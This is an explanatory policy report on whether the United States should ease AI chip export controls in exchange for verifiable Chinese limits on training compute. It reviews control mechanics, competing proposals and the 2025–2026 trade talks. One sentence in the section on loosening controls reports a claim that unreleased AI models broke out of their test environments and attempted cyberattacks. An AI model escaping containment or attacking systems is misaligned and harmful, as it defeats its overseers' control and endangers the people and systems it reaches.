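# Trading relief from AI chip export controls for verifiable compute limits in a US–China deal

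## What the exchange would involve

Since October 2022, the United States has progressively restricted China's access to chips for advanced AI, the memory those chips use, chipmaking machines, and foreign factories that could manufacture Chinese designs. Some analysts propose that the United States ease some of these export controls if China accepts a limit on its AI computing that the United States or a third party could verify.

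No such deal exists. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two governments have reached smaller agreements. One is to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Another, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, is that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither agreement limits compute.

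Negotiators would have to agree on which chip export controls the United States would ease, what limits on compute China would accept, how to verify compliance, and what would happen after a breach.

Relief could be a licence for a particular shipment, a higher performance threshold, a quota or a full repeal, and it could cover chips, memory, equipment or access to foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs). The choice matters because a finished chip adds a fixed amount of computing power, while a machine for making chips adds to what China can produce in every year that it runs. Since November 2026, the two sides can also bargain over rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes the controls and issues licences, announced a rule against reaching restricted chips through data centres in third countries in *BIS Issues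 Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

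China could agree to limit the size of any single training run, the total stock of AI chips in the country, or what those chips may do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for limiting computing rather than data or algorithms: large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, so others can detect them; governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers; and arithmetic operations, or FLOP, can be counted. The EU AI Act already uses such a count, placing extra duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

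The effect of a fixed compute ceiling would change over time, though. By Ansari's figures, training compute for leading systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a developer whose largest run was a sixteenth of the ceiling would reach it in about two years. Better algorithms would make the ceiling less restrictive, since they get more ability out of the same number of operations.

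Checking compliance with a compute limit is harder than choosing the limit. Ansari separates monitoring (seeing what chips are doing), verification (proving that a claim of compliance is true) and enforcement (constraining or penalising whoever breaks the rule). Governments' existing compute rules depend on developers' own reports, and the tools a treaty would need most, such as meters inside the chips, are the least mature.

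China could resume large training runs at any time, but the United States could not recall chips already in Chinese data centres. Washington's main remedy for a breach would be to stop granting licences and withhold any chips it had not yet delivered. China could also retaliate. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Beijing has answered US controls with restrictions on germanium, gallium and rare earth magnets, and with antitrust cases.

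### Chips, memory, machines and factories

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of text or other data through the model and adjusts the weights until its outputs improve. In inference, the finished model uses those weights to answer queries. Both mostly repeat one small step, multiplying two numbers and adding a third. By industry convention, that step counts as two floating-point operations (FLOP). An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend, performs an enormous number of these steps in parallel.

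High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips mounted right beside the processor to deliver weights and intermediate results fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. If a model's weights take up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 6,500 gigabytes a second, the chip can go through the full set of weights at most 65 times a second, however fast its arithmetic is. This limit matters especially in inference, where a typical language model goes through its weights again for each fragment of text it adds to an answer. The Congressional Research Service notes that some experts regard HBM as a key chokepoint in China's production of advanced AI chips.

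Training a leading model takes thousands of chips. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second would need more than a thousand years at full speed to complete 10^25 FLOP. A developer who wants to finish in 90 days needs about 4,300 of them, or about 43,000 for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The true counts are higher because real chips spend part of their time waiting. The chips also have to exchange results constantly during training, so the speed of the links between them matters nearly as much as the speed of the chips.

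Making the chips requires another set of suppliers. Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto silicon, and the best ones come from the Dutch company ASML. Other machines deposit thin layers of material or etch them away. Few chip designers own factories with this equipment. Nvidia has its chips made by foundries, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei also obtained Ascend chips from TSMC by ordering through other design firms, until the US government told TSMC to stop in 2024.

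Washington has something to offer because the AI chip industry is very concentrated. Chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to *Beyond Chips*, a review of the controls by the American Action Forum, a think tank. Washington can't offer very much on chipmaking equipment without its allies, because the United States accounted for 41 percent of that industry's value added in 2024, and Europe and Japan for 24 percent each.

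### How a US control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists controlled items in the Commerce Control List, with AI chips under entry 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. An exporter needs a licence to ship a listed chip to China, and officials judge the application under a review policy set out in the regulations. They refuse by default under a presumption of denial, whereas case-by-case review has no default and they weigh each application on its facts. The two policies differ less than their names suggest, because BIS can still approve an individual application under a presumption of denial, as it clarified in 2023.

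BIS can therefore ease a control without taking anything off the list. It did so for the H200 and weaker chips in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which kept the licence requirement and changed the review policy from presumption of denial to case by case. An applicant has to certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will face no delay in their own orders;
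- shipments to China will come to no more than half of what US customers receive;
- the buyer will screen remote users;
- an independent US laboratory will test the chips before they leave.

These requirements all apply to companies. The Chinese government makes no commitments, and nobody has to report the size of the models trained on the chips.

Besides controlling items, the US keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people whose activities US officials consider contrary to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to sell to them. The list's weakness is that it applies only to those it names. In November 2020 Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor business to a Chinese state-backed consortium. BIS did not list Honor, and Honor resumed buying from American firms.

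For chips, the main yardstick is total processing performance, which BIS introduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is short:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Chips usually run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length puts results for different lengths on one scale. The chip from the training example, which performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. If it performs 600 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers, it also scores 600 × 8 = 4,800. If the scores differ across bit lengths, the highest one counts.

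The strictest chip control begins at 4,800, the score used in the example. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips with a performance density of at least 5.92 points per square millimetre. A chip scoring exactly 1,600 reaches that density if its circuitry covers about 270 square millimetres or less. Without some rule of this kind, a designer could split one forbidden chip into several permitted ones.

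The January 2026 policy covers chips that score below 21,000 on the same scale, with a separate cap on memory speed. With chips just under that ceiling, this relief reduces the number needed for the 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP from 43,000 to roughly 9,800.

### From October 2022 to January 2025

Before 2022 Washington mostly targeted individual companies, above all Huawei. In October 2022 BIS began restricting exports of whole classes of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so the company made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, cutting the speed of the chip-to-chip link from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. A year later BIS rewrote the thresholds around total processing performance and density, which covered both chips, and Nvidia responded with the H20, a cut-down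 H100 suited to inference. If a deal defines relief by a performance threshold, chipmakers can be expected to design chips that fall just under it.

The controls kept widening in the meantime. The United States negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their equipment controls closer to its own. In December 2024 BIS added country-wide controls on HBM and put 140 more Chinese and China-linked entities on the Entity List. On 15 January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Eighteen close partners could buy freely, most other countries would get a cumulative allocation of computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Those allocations are still the closest US regulation has come to capping a country's stock of AI chips, although the United States set them without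 the buyers' agreement.

### Trading for magnets and trading for limits

The United States has already eased export controls in exchange for things other than compute limits. In July 2025 BIS dropped its licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

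In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) calls the general idea a strategy of leverage, in which Washington uses AI exports to extract concessions. He contrasts it with a strategy of control, which would keep the best technology within a small club of allies, and a strategy of diffusion, which would sell it widely. He was thinking more of countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia than of China. Trading chips for magnets and trading them for compute limits would both count as leverage, but they are very different deals.

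In a deal over magnets, the United States soon knows whether China has complied, because it can check whether the magnets reach the factory. A compute limit is harder to verify because China would be promising not to do something inside buildings that Americans can't normally enter. Every chip sold under the deal would also add to the computing power that the deal is meant to limit, a problem that deals over magnets or tariffs don't have.

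The argument for attempting the harder trade comes from the reason for the controls. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security justified them on the grounds that advanced AI models could help China design and use weapons and surveillance systems. A limit on Chinese training runs might reduce that risk if China kept to it, whereas a tariff cut of any size would not.

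## Proposals to trade the controls, and the case against trading them

People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous and that China is a rival still disagree about whether Washington should trade away its chip controls, and for what. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note from 2 December 2026, contrasts a transactional approach to China with robust enforcement of the controls, and considers a middle path more likely. The idea of offering chips in exchange for AI safety predates that debate and began as an offer to countries other than China.

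### Chips for Peace and the strategy of leverage

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed a club of states built around the United States and its democratic allies. He took the name from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology under international oversight. Members of the club would commit:

- to regulate frontier AI at home under common safety standards;
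- to share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out;
- to stop nonmembers from undercutting the rest of the agreement, with tools such as export controls on chips and cloud computing.

The scheme depends on the allies' control over the chip supply chain. O'Keefe puts their share of its value at more than 90 percent. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software.

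China would get nothing at first, as the club's most important nonmember. O'Keefe leaves open whether it could join later, and he concedes that the club would be much weaker without China if China built its own chip industry. A successful Chinese chip industry would also give China less reason to join for access to foreign chips. If China did join, it would gain that access in return for accepting safety rules on dangerous models and monitoring of its large computing providers. O'Keefe doesn't propose a cap on anyone's total compute.

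He acknowledges the main weakness, which is that a state could join, collect chips and model weights, and leave with them. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) add that this happened under the original Atoms for Peace, when some of the technology and trained people it spread ended up in weapons programmes.

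A later proposal, the "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would let countries buy large amounts of state-of-the-art computing power if they sign and keep verifiable commitments on safe and secure chip practices. This resembles the bargain with China, but it would be a treaty open to many countries.

The strategy of leverage that Winter-Levy described in December 2024 is less specific about what Washington should ask for. Some of its supporters want only AI-related conditions, such as incident reporting, protection of model weights and registries that track where chips end up. Others would accept almost any useful concession, including votes at the United Nations. The strategy wouldn't offer chips to China, and some of the concessions would work against China's interests. A Gulf state, for example, might get chips in return for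 dropping Huawei or ending joint military exercises with China.

Winter-Levy's warnings about bargaining still apply to China. The United States could undervalue its chips and give them up for minor concessions, or overvalue them and get no deal. Delay also reduces American leverage as Chinese chip production grows.

### Keeping the controls until China signs

Some people who want a treaty to pause or slow AI are also firm supporters of the controls. They reason as follows:

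1. China will accept a limit only if it prefers the limit to an open race.
2. It will prefer the limit if it expects to lose the race.
3. It expects to lose partly because the controls keep it short of compute.
4. If Washington equalises compute before there is a treaty, China no longer has a reason to sign.

On this view relief is something China should receive for signing, and early relief is a wasted payment.

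*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates how much harder a pause is to enforce when both countries have equal compute. It examines a verified pause like the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, stop frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. In the model, a country that is six months behind when the pause begins and secretly continues development needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Inspectors then have little more than a third of the time to catch it, so deterrence takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring (12 ÷ 4.4).

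This supports the case for waiting, but it is also a problem for a deal that relaxes the controls at signing. Any chips China received then would let it cheat more quickly for as long as the treaty lasted. Keeping the controls until signing gives China a reason to sign but doesn't address its ability to cheat afterward.

The best reply is that a threat persuades a government to negotiate only if that government believes the threat will stop once it agrees, and Washington introduced the controls in 2022 without offering to lift them in exchange for a mutual limit. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. If officials in Beijing believe that, they may read tighter controls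 as proof that no agreement would end them.

China would also have to accept the terms. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, think it will refuse any deal to pace AI development that puts it permanently in second place. The Effective Altruism Forum user alesziegler similarly expects either a continuing race or an equal ceiling for both countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), likewise proposes that a coalition led by both countries restrict the scale of training.

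Goldstein and Salib want Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal, rather than drop the pressure. Eighteen months earlier, their *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) had called international collaboration the rational response to Chinese advances. The two positions are compatible, but the later one relies much more on coercion.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, goes further than any of them. He told The Wire China (2025) that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation", because frontier AI will confer military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender to China. His position avoids having to decide what the controls are worth in a trade, but it is harder to defend if they lose their value over time. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First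 Meets Safety First*, accept that the controls have slowed China but think they only delay its getting very powerful AI. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, also finds that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. If they are right, a government that never trades the controls will eventually be unable to get anything in return for lifting them. Brundage and Werner therefore want an "AI deal" soon, with commitments that each side could check, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They don't propose offering chip relief in exchange.

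### McGuire's case for maximum pressure

Chris McGuire led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department. Ahead of the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026, McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argued for the Council on Foreign Relations that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. In his view Chinese leaders worry more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models, and they would treat any limit on Chinese AI as a form of arms control, which they distrust. He sees three ways to change their minds:

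- loosen the controls, let China catch up, and hope that it honours an agreement and doesn't use its stronger AI against the United States;
- tighten the controls in a "maximum pressure" campaign that widens the American lead;
- keep the present policy and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The last option draws on the history of US–Soviet nuclear talks, which produced nothing of substance before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within nine months of the crisis, the two countries had signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. McGuire thinks Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience, and he doesn't want to wait for a disaster to change that. He rejects loosening the controls because it would make American security depend on Chinese goodwill.

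The remaining option is pressure. McGuire estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States and that much tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He expects that if China were that far behind and afraid of American AI, it would value even modest constraints on the United States. He also expects it to comply, because it would fear that superior American models would detect cheating and that reprisals would follow.

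None of McGuire's options is quite the trade under debate. In the loosening option, Washington grants relief first, with no guarantee that China will reciprocate. McGuire doesn't consider granting relief in stages, each after inspectors confirm a Chinese step, because he thinks any agreement would currently be impossible to verify. Much of his case against trading therefore depends on his claim that current inspection methods are inadequate, and better methods would weaken it.

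Pressure may also make a deal harder to reach. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists believe arms control concessions weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. Mark Beall, who favours a deal, recounts in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that when he mentioned the growth of US–Soviet nuclear coordination to a Chinese counterpart in Beijing, the counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." People who have drawn that lesson seem unlikely to sign when they are weakest. The United States would also have less reason to accept limits on itself once it was two years ahead. Brundage and Werner fear that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, they might cut corners on safety or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan.

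### The 2024 dialogue and the case for separate talks

McGuire supports a dialogue with China on AI safety if it excludes export controls. He cites the official US–China AI dialogue of 2024, where by his account the United States sent leading technical experts who outlined the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls. He concludes that Beijing uses safety talks to seek the technology it needs to catch up.

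In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give a different explanation of the same meeting, held in Geneva that May. They write that the American team, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, met with political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted to politics and trade. They recommend sending both senior officials and technical experts next time.

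Both accounts are American, and they agree on who attended and what China talked about, so the meeting can't be used to determine whether the cause was Chinese strategy or poorly matched delegations. But Chinese officials cared enough about the controls to raise them at a meeting on another subject. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to trade the controls, because a deal would require China to want relief from them.

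McGuire called the 2024 session the only one of its kind, but the two governments have since held a new AI dialogue, in September 2026, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. They set the next exchange for no later than November, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

Like McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chips out of these talks, but they don't want the talks to become a negotiation at all. They propose that each side describe its methods for testing models and reducing risks, and adopt whatever it finds useful for its own reasons. They reject letting China have more powerful chips in return for constraints on its open-source models. Thorbecke agrees that Washington shouldn't exchange chip access for safety promises, since the risks cross borders whatever happens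 to trade.

This approach suits measures that a country would take anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander's model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, where neither side's restraint depended on the other's. A compute limit is different because a government that gave up training runs while its rival continued would lose the benefits of those runs and might gain very little safety. It would therefore want the conditions and inspections that a technical exchange leaves out.

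### Doubts about chips as leverage

Other critics doubt that the controls are worth much in a bargain, or that a bargain over AI is possible at all. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives three reasons why chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Smugglers get around the controls, reportedly through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Developers such as DeepSeek use better algorithms to get more out of limited hardware. And economic gains increasingly depend on how widely a society uses AI, and smaller models and weaker chips may be enough for that. Chatham House would supplement the chip controls with thresholds on training compute, restrictions on who can run which queries on a model, and identity checks on cloud customers.

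The argument is more persuasive against the idea of a permanent US advantage than against the value of chips today. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, and McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026. Better algorithms don't close that gap, because a developer with more chips can use the same algorithms. If the advantage is real but shrinking, it makes sense to trade it early.

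Technology analyst Paul Triolo argues in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, mid-2025) that the controls are an obstacle to safety, because no safety regime for advanced AI can work without China and China won't take part while Washington tries to hold it back. He adds that a race for a decisive lead could push Beijing to act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the best AI chips. He proposes, among other remedies, a bilateral forum in which the United States might reduce controls on some hardware, such as inference chips, to build confidence.

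The talks of 2024 and 2026 both took place with controls in force, which counts against the stronger part of his claim. But they haven't produced any limit on compute, so he may still be right about the more ambitious agreements. A gesture might also earn less goodwill than he hopes. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Washington's conditional chip approvals are a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and denying China a stable source of advanced computing, not a sign of broader softening.

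Charlie Andrade's student essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), published at the University of California San Diego, supplies a more general test. He takes from the political scientist William Norris three conditions for economic pressure to work:

- the state applying it needs the trade less than its target does;
- the target can't buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price;
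- the demand is small enough for the target to afford.

Andrade thinks that a decade of US tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions. Much of his evidence concerns ordinary trade, where companies moved their sourcing to Vietnam or Mexico, but the most advanced AI chips have far fewer suppliers. The condition about the size of the demand is harder for a compute deal to meet. China won't accept a limit that would keep it behind for good in exchange for more H200s.

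Andrade argues that the time to agree on rules is running out, for reasons unrelated to chip supply. About two dozen organisations across both countries are at the frontier, few enough for governments to summon their chief executives by name. A rule such as outside audits of very large training runs is therefore practical now, but will be less so once powerful models and the companies selling them have spread. Andrade would rely on shared danger, rather than an offer of chips, to bring both governments into an agreement.

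Dodge and Hochberg reject the whole enterprise. Arms control counts weapons and caps them, and they call it a category error to apply that logic to AI, a general-purpose capability. One model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would find the same inventory both times. They also expect China to sign and cheat while the rule of law holds American companies to the terms. (They disclose that Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, largely wrote the section with the category-error argument, which they edited.)

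They are right that an inspector can't learn what a model is for by counting chips, but a limit on compute would apply whatever the model's purpose. Dodge and Hochberg maintain that computing time doesn't lend itself to inspections or ceilings either, but they also want strict controls on hardware, cloud access and chips already abroad, and enforcing those would take much of the same tracking. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) discuss methods that governments could put in place in about a year to check where controlled chips are, who uses them and whether the use is prohibited. They think the methods could also help monitor international agreements. Covering chips that China makes for itself would require separate arrangements and China's consent.

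### Loosening the controls without a deal

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) also supports relief, but without asking China for anything in return. It defends the decision to license the H200, arguing that strict controls make sense if a few years' delay would let American companies reach superintelligence first, but that if progress has levelled off, they mainly shut US suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and leave it to Chinese chips.

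Progress had not levelled off. About six weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. According to Goldstein and Salib, by the autumn unreleased models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for a slowdown. The commentary's point about lost sales still holds, but its own reasoning now favours strict controls, since it grants that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence were close and required chips that only the United States had.

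AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes loosening the controls more cautiously. Washington would aim for a fixed compute advantage instead of the largest possible one, and would peg the quality of the chips it sold to the performance of China's own. Quantity matters as much as quality, because Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s. Relief without conditions gives away what Washington could have traded for a compute limit. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) similarly criticizes the H200 decision because Washington got little in return for chips that China didn't want.

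### What each position assumes

The positions differ mainly over what China wants, how long the American advantage will last and whether inspectors could catch cheating, and less over the value of a safe outcome. These assumptions affect one another. Someone who expects decisive AI within two years can regard an 18-month lead as worth almost any sacrifice, while someone who expects a slower contest will give more weight to lost sales and the growth of China's chip industry. Distrust of Beijing rules out a deal only if verification is also poor. Verification is the easiest of the three to test before signing a deal, because the two countries could try inspection methods at a few data centres, whereas no trial would reveal what Chinese leaders will want in five years.

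| Position | Chinese motives | Timeline | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Might accept safety rules to gain access and avert catastrophe | Allied leverage lasts until China has its own chip supply | Inspections and peer review might suffice, but nobody has proved it |
| Controls until signature | Will sign only to escape a race it expects to lose | The controls keep their force until there is a treaty | Grows harder as the compute gap closes |
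| McGuire | Wants to catch up and uses talks to get technology | Tighter controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months | Impossible now; a larger US lead would help |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Shares an interest in reducing some technical risks | Trust has to build gradually | Unnecessary, because neither side makes a conditional promise |
| Chatham House | Will work around any single control | The chokepoint is already eroding | Requires several layers and allied coordination |
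| The Cairo Review | Would cooperate more if Washington eased the pressure | About two years from mid-2025 to build guardrails | Relies on open models and shared testing |
| China Focus | Fears some of the same dangers but won't give up self-sufficiency | A few years, while the laboratories are few | Outside audits and tests are feasible |
| Dodge and Hochberg | Intends to cheat | Chokepoints could last up to ten years with strict policy | Almost impossible |
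| Brookings | Pursues self-reliance whatever Washington sells | No superintelligence soon, a premise now out of date | Checks on buyers are enough |

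## How chip controls were used in US–China talks, 2025–2026

The United States eased its export controls on China several times in 2025. In return it received rare earth magnets, promises to buy farm goods and a share of Nvidia's revenue, and China never accepted a limit on computing. The two governments began formal talks on AI safety in 2026, but American negotiators kept chips out of them.

| Date | What Washington did | What it received | Discussion of AI safety |
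|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Blocked Nvidia's H20 | Nothing at the time | None |
| July 2025 | Promised H20 licences | Rare earth magnets | None |
| August 2025 | Issued the licences | A promised 15% of revenue | None |
| November 2025 | Suspended an expansion of the Entity List and cut tariffs | Rare earths, soybean purchases, an end to retaliation against US chipmakers | Xi named AI as a possible area for cooperation |
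| December 2025 | Announced H200 sales | 25% of revenue | None |
| September 2026 | Kept chips out of the talks and extended the tariff truce | Coal purchases and more talks on rare earths | An incident channel and a planned dialogue |
| November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres | Nothing | "Minimum guardrails", undefined |

### The H20 and the magnets

Nvidia's H20 chip has a total processing performance of about 2,400, half the level at which the strictest control begins, but its fast memory makes it useful for inference. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to ship the H20, or any chip with similar memory or link speeds, to China. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors that the decision could cost it $5.5 billion in unsold stock and orders it had already placed.

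The block came during a tariff war. By mid-April American tariffs on most Chinese goods had reached 145 percent, and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 percent. On 4 April China had also begun to require export licences for seven rare earth elements and the magnets that contain them. Manufacturers use these metals to make strong, heat-resistant magnets for car motors, missiles and fighter jets. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the magnets. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May.

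The two governments agreed in Geneva on 12 May to cut their tariffs for 90 days, and American officials believed that China had also promised to allow magnet exports. When shipments stayed slow, the United States cut off sales of chip-design software to China at the end of the month. After further talks in London in June, the United States restored access to the software in exchange for magnets. On 14 July, Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it that it would also get licences for the H20.

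Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 had been part of the deal over magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the control on it a negotiating chip. The magnets may not have been the only reason for easing the control. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had lobbied Trump to ease it, and some officials thought it better for Chinese developers to depend on American chips than on Huawei's.

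The H20 block lasted three months and the software block about five weeks. Officials called the H20 a security risk in April, then lifted the block in July although the chip had not changed. Observers in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington will give up a security control for an economic concession. This helps the case for a compute deal by showing that the controls are negotiable, but it also set a precedent for trading them for concessions unrelated to AI.

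### A share of the revenue

The US government granted the H20 licences in August 2025, when Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China. Trump said that he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. At the end of the month, Nvidia told investors that the government had still not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

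China conceded nothing in this arrangement, since the money would have come from American companies. The arrangement would also have given Washington a financial reason to allow more chip sales, when a compute limit requires a reason to restrict them. At 15 percent, the government would have earned $150 million on every $1 billion of sales, and it would have lost some of that income by enforcing a quota.

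### China's request for memory, and the Blackwell question

Beijing was more interested in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than in the H20. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted export controls on HBM eased as part of a trade deal. An H20 adds one chip to a Chinese data centre, whereas a supply of HBM would help Huawei and other Chinese designers finish their own chips, which they could sell without an American licence. Washington didn't grant the request, but it is still one of the clearest public signs of what China would ask for in a larger deal.

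Trump, meanwhile, was considering allowing China a more powerful chip from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100 and H200. Nvidia was preparing a Blackwell chip for China, the B30A, with about half the computing power of its best model. In August Trump said he might allow a Blackwell chip with performance reduced by 30 to 50 percent. On his way to meet Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, he said he expected to discuss Blackwell there.

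After the meeting, Trump said they had discussed chips but not Blackwell. He said China would talk to Nvidia about its purchases, with the US government acting as a kind of referee. Within days, the White House ruled out Blackwell sales to China for the time being. The public debate over the B30A was about whether the chip was too advanced to sell, and did not cover what China might promise about its own AI in exchange.

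### The November 2025 truce

The Busan meeting did produce relief from a different export control. On 29 September 2025 BIS had extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by a company on the list.

China announced much broader rare earth controls ten days later. Foreign manufacturers would have needed a Chinese licence for some goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. The United States has long used a similar rule for chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Chinese officials would have reviewed case by case any application involving advanced chips or AI with military uses. Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff.

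Both governments then backed down. The United States suspended the Entity List expansion for a year and halved a 20 percent tariff that it had imposed over fentanyl. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists what China agreed to do in return:

- halt the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl;
- "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals;
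- end its retaliation against American chipmakers and other large companies.

China also promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028.

Much of what each side gained was the removal of measures the other had announced in the previous few weeks. But for the second time in four months, China had used an export control of its own to undo an American one. AI came up only briefly, when Xi mentioned it in Busan as one of several possible areas for cooperation, along with telephone fraud and infectious diseases.

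### The H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with the US government taking a 25 percent share. The H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20. Trump said that he had told Xi and that Xi had responded positively. Washington was now offering a much better chip than it had in the summer, and the payment would again come from an American company.

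In January 2026 the administration placed a 25 percent import tariff on chips of this kind, which let it collect the money without taxing exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the export licence requires laboratory tests in the United States, and the tariff applies when the chips arrive there.

The government has probably not earned much from it. Bessent said in November 2026, according to AsiaOne, that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence and that there had been few Chinese orders. Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying.

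### Beijing and Washington, May and September 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said that the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals. The two governments agreed in principle to set up a Board of Trade, where they would negotiate lower tariffs. The board covers only goods that neither government considers strategic, which excludes AI chips.

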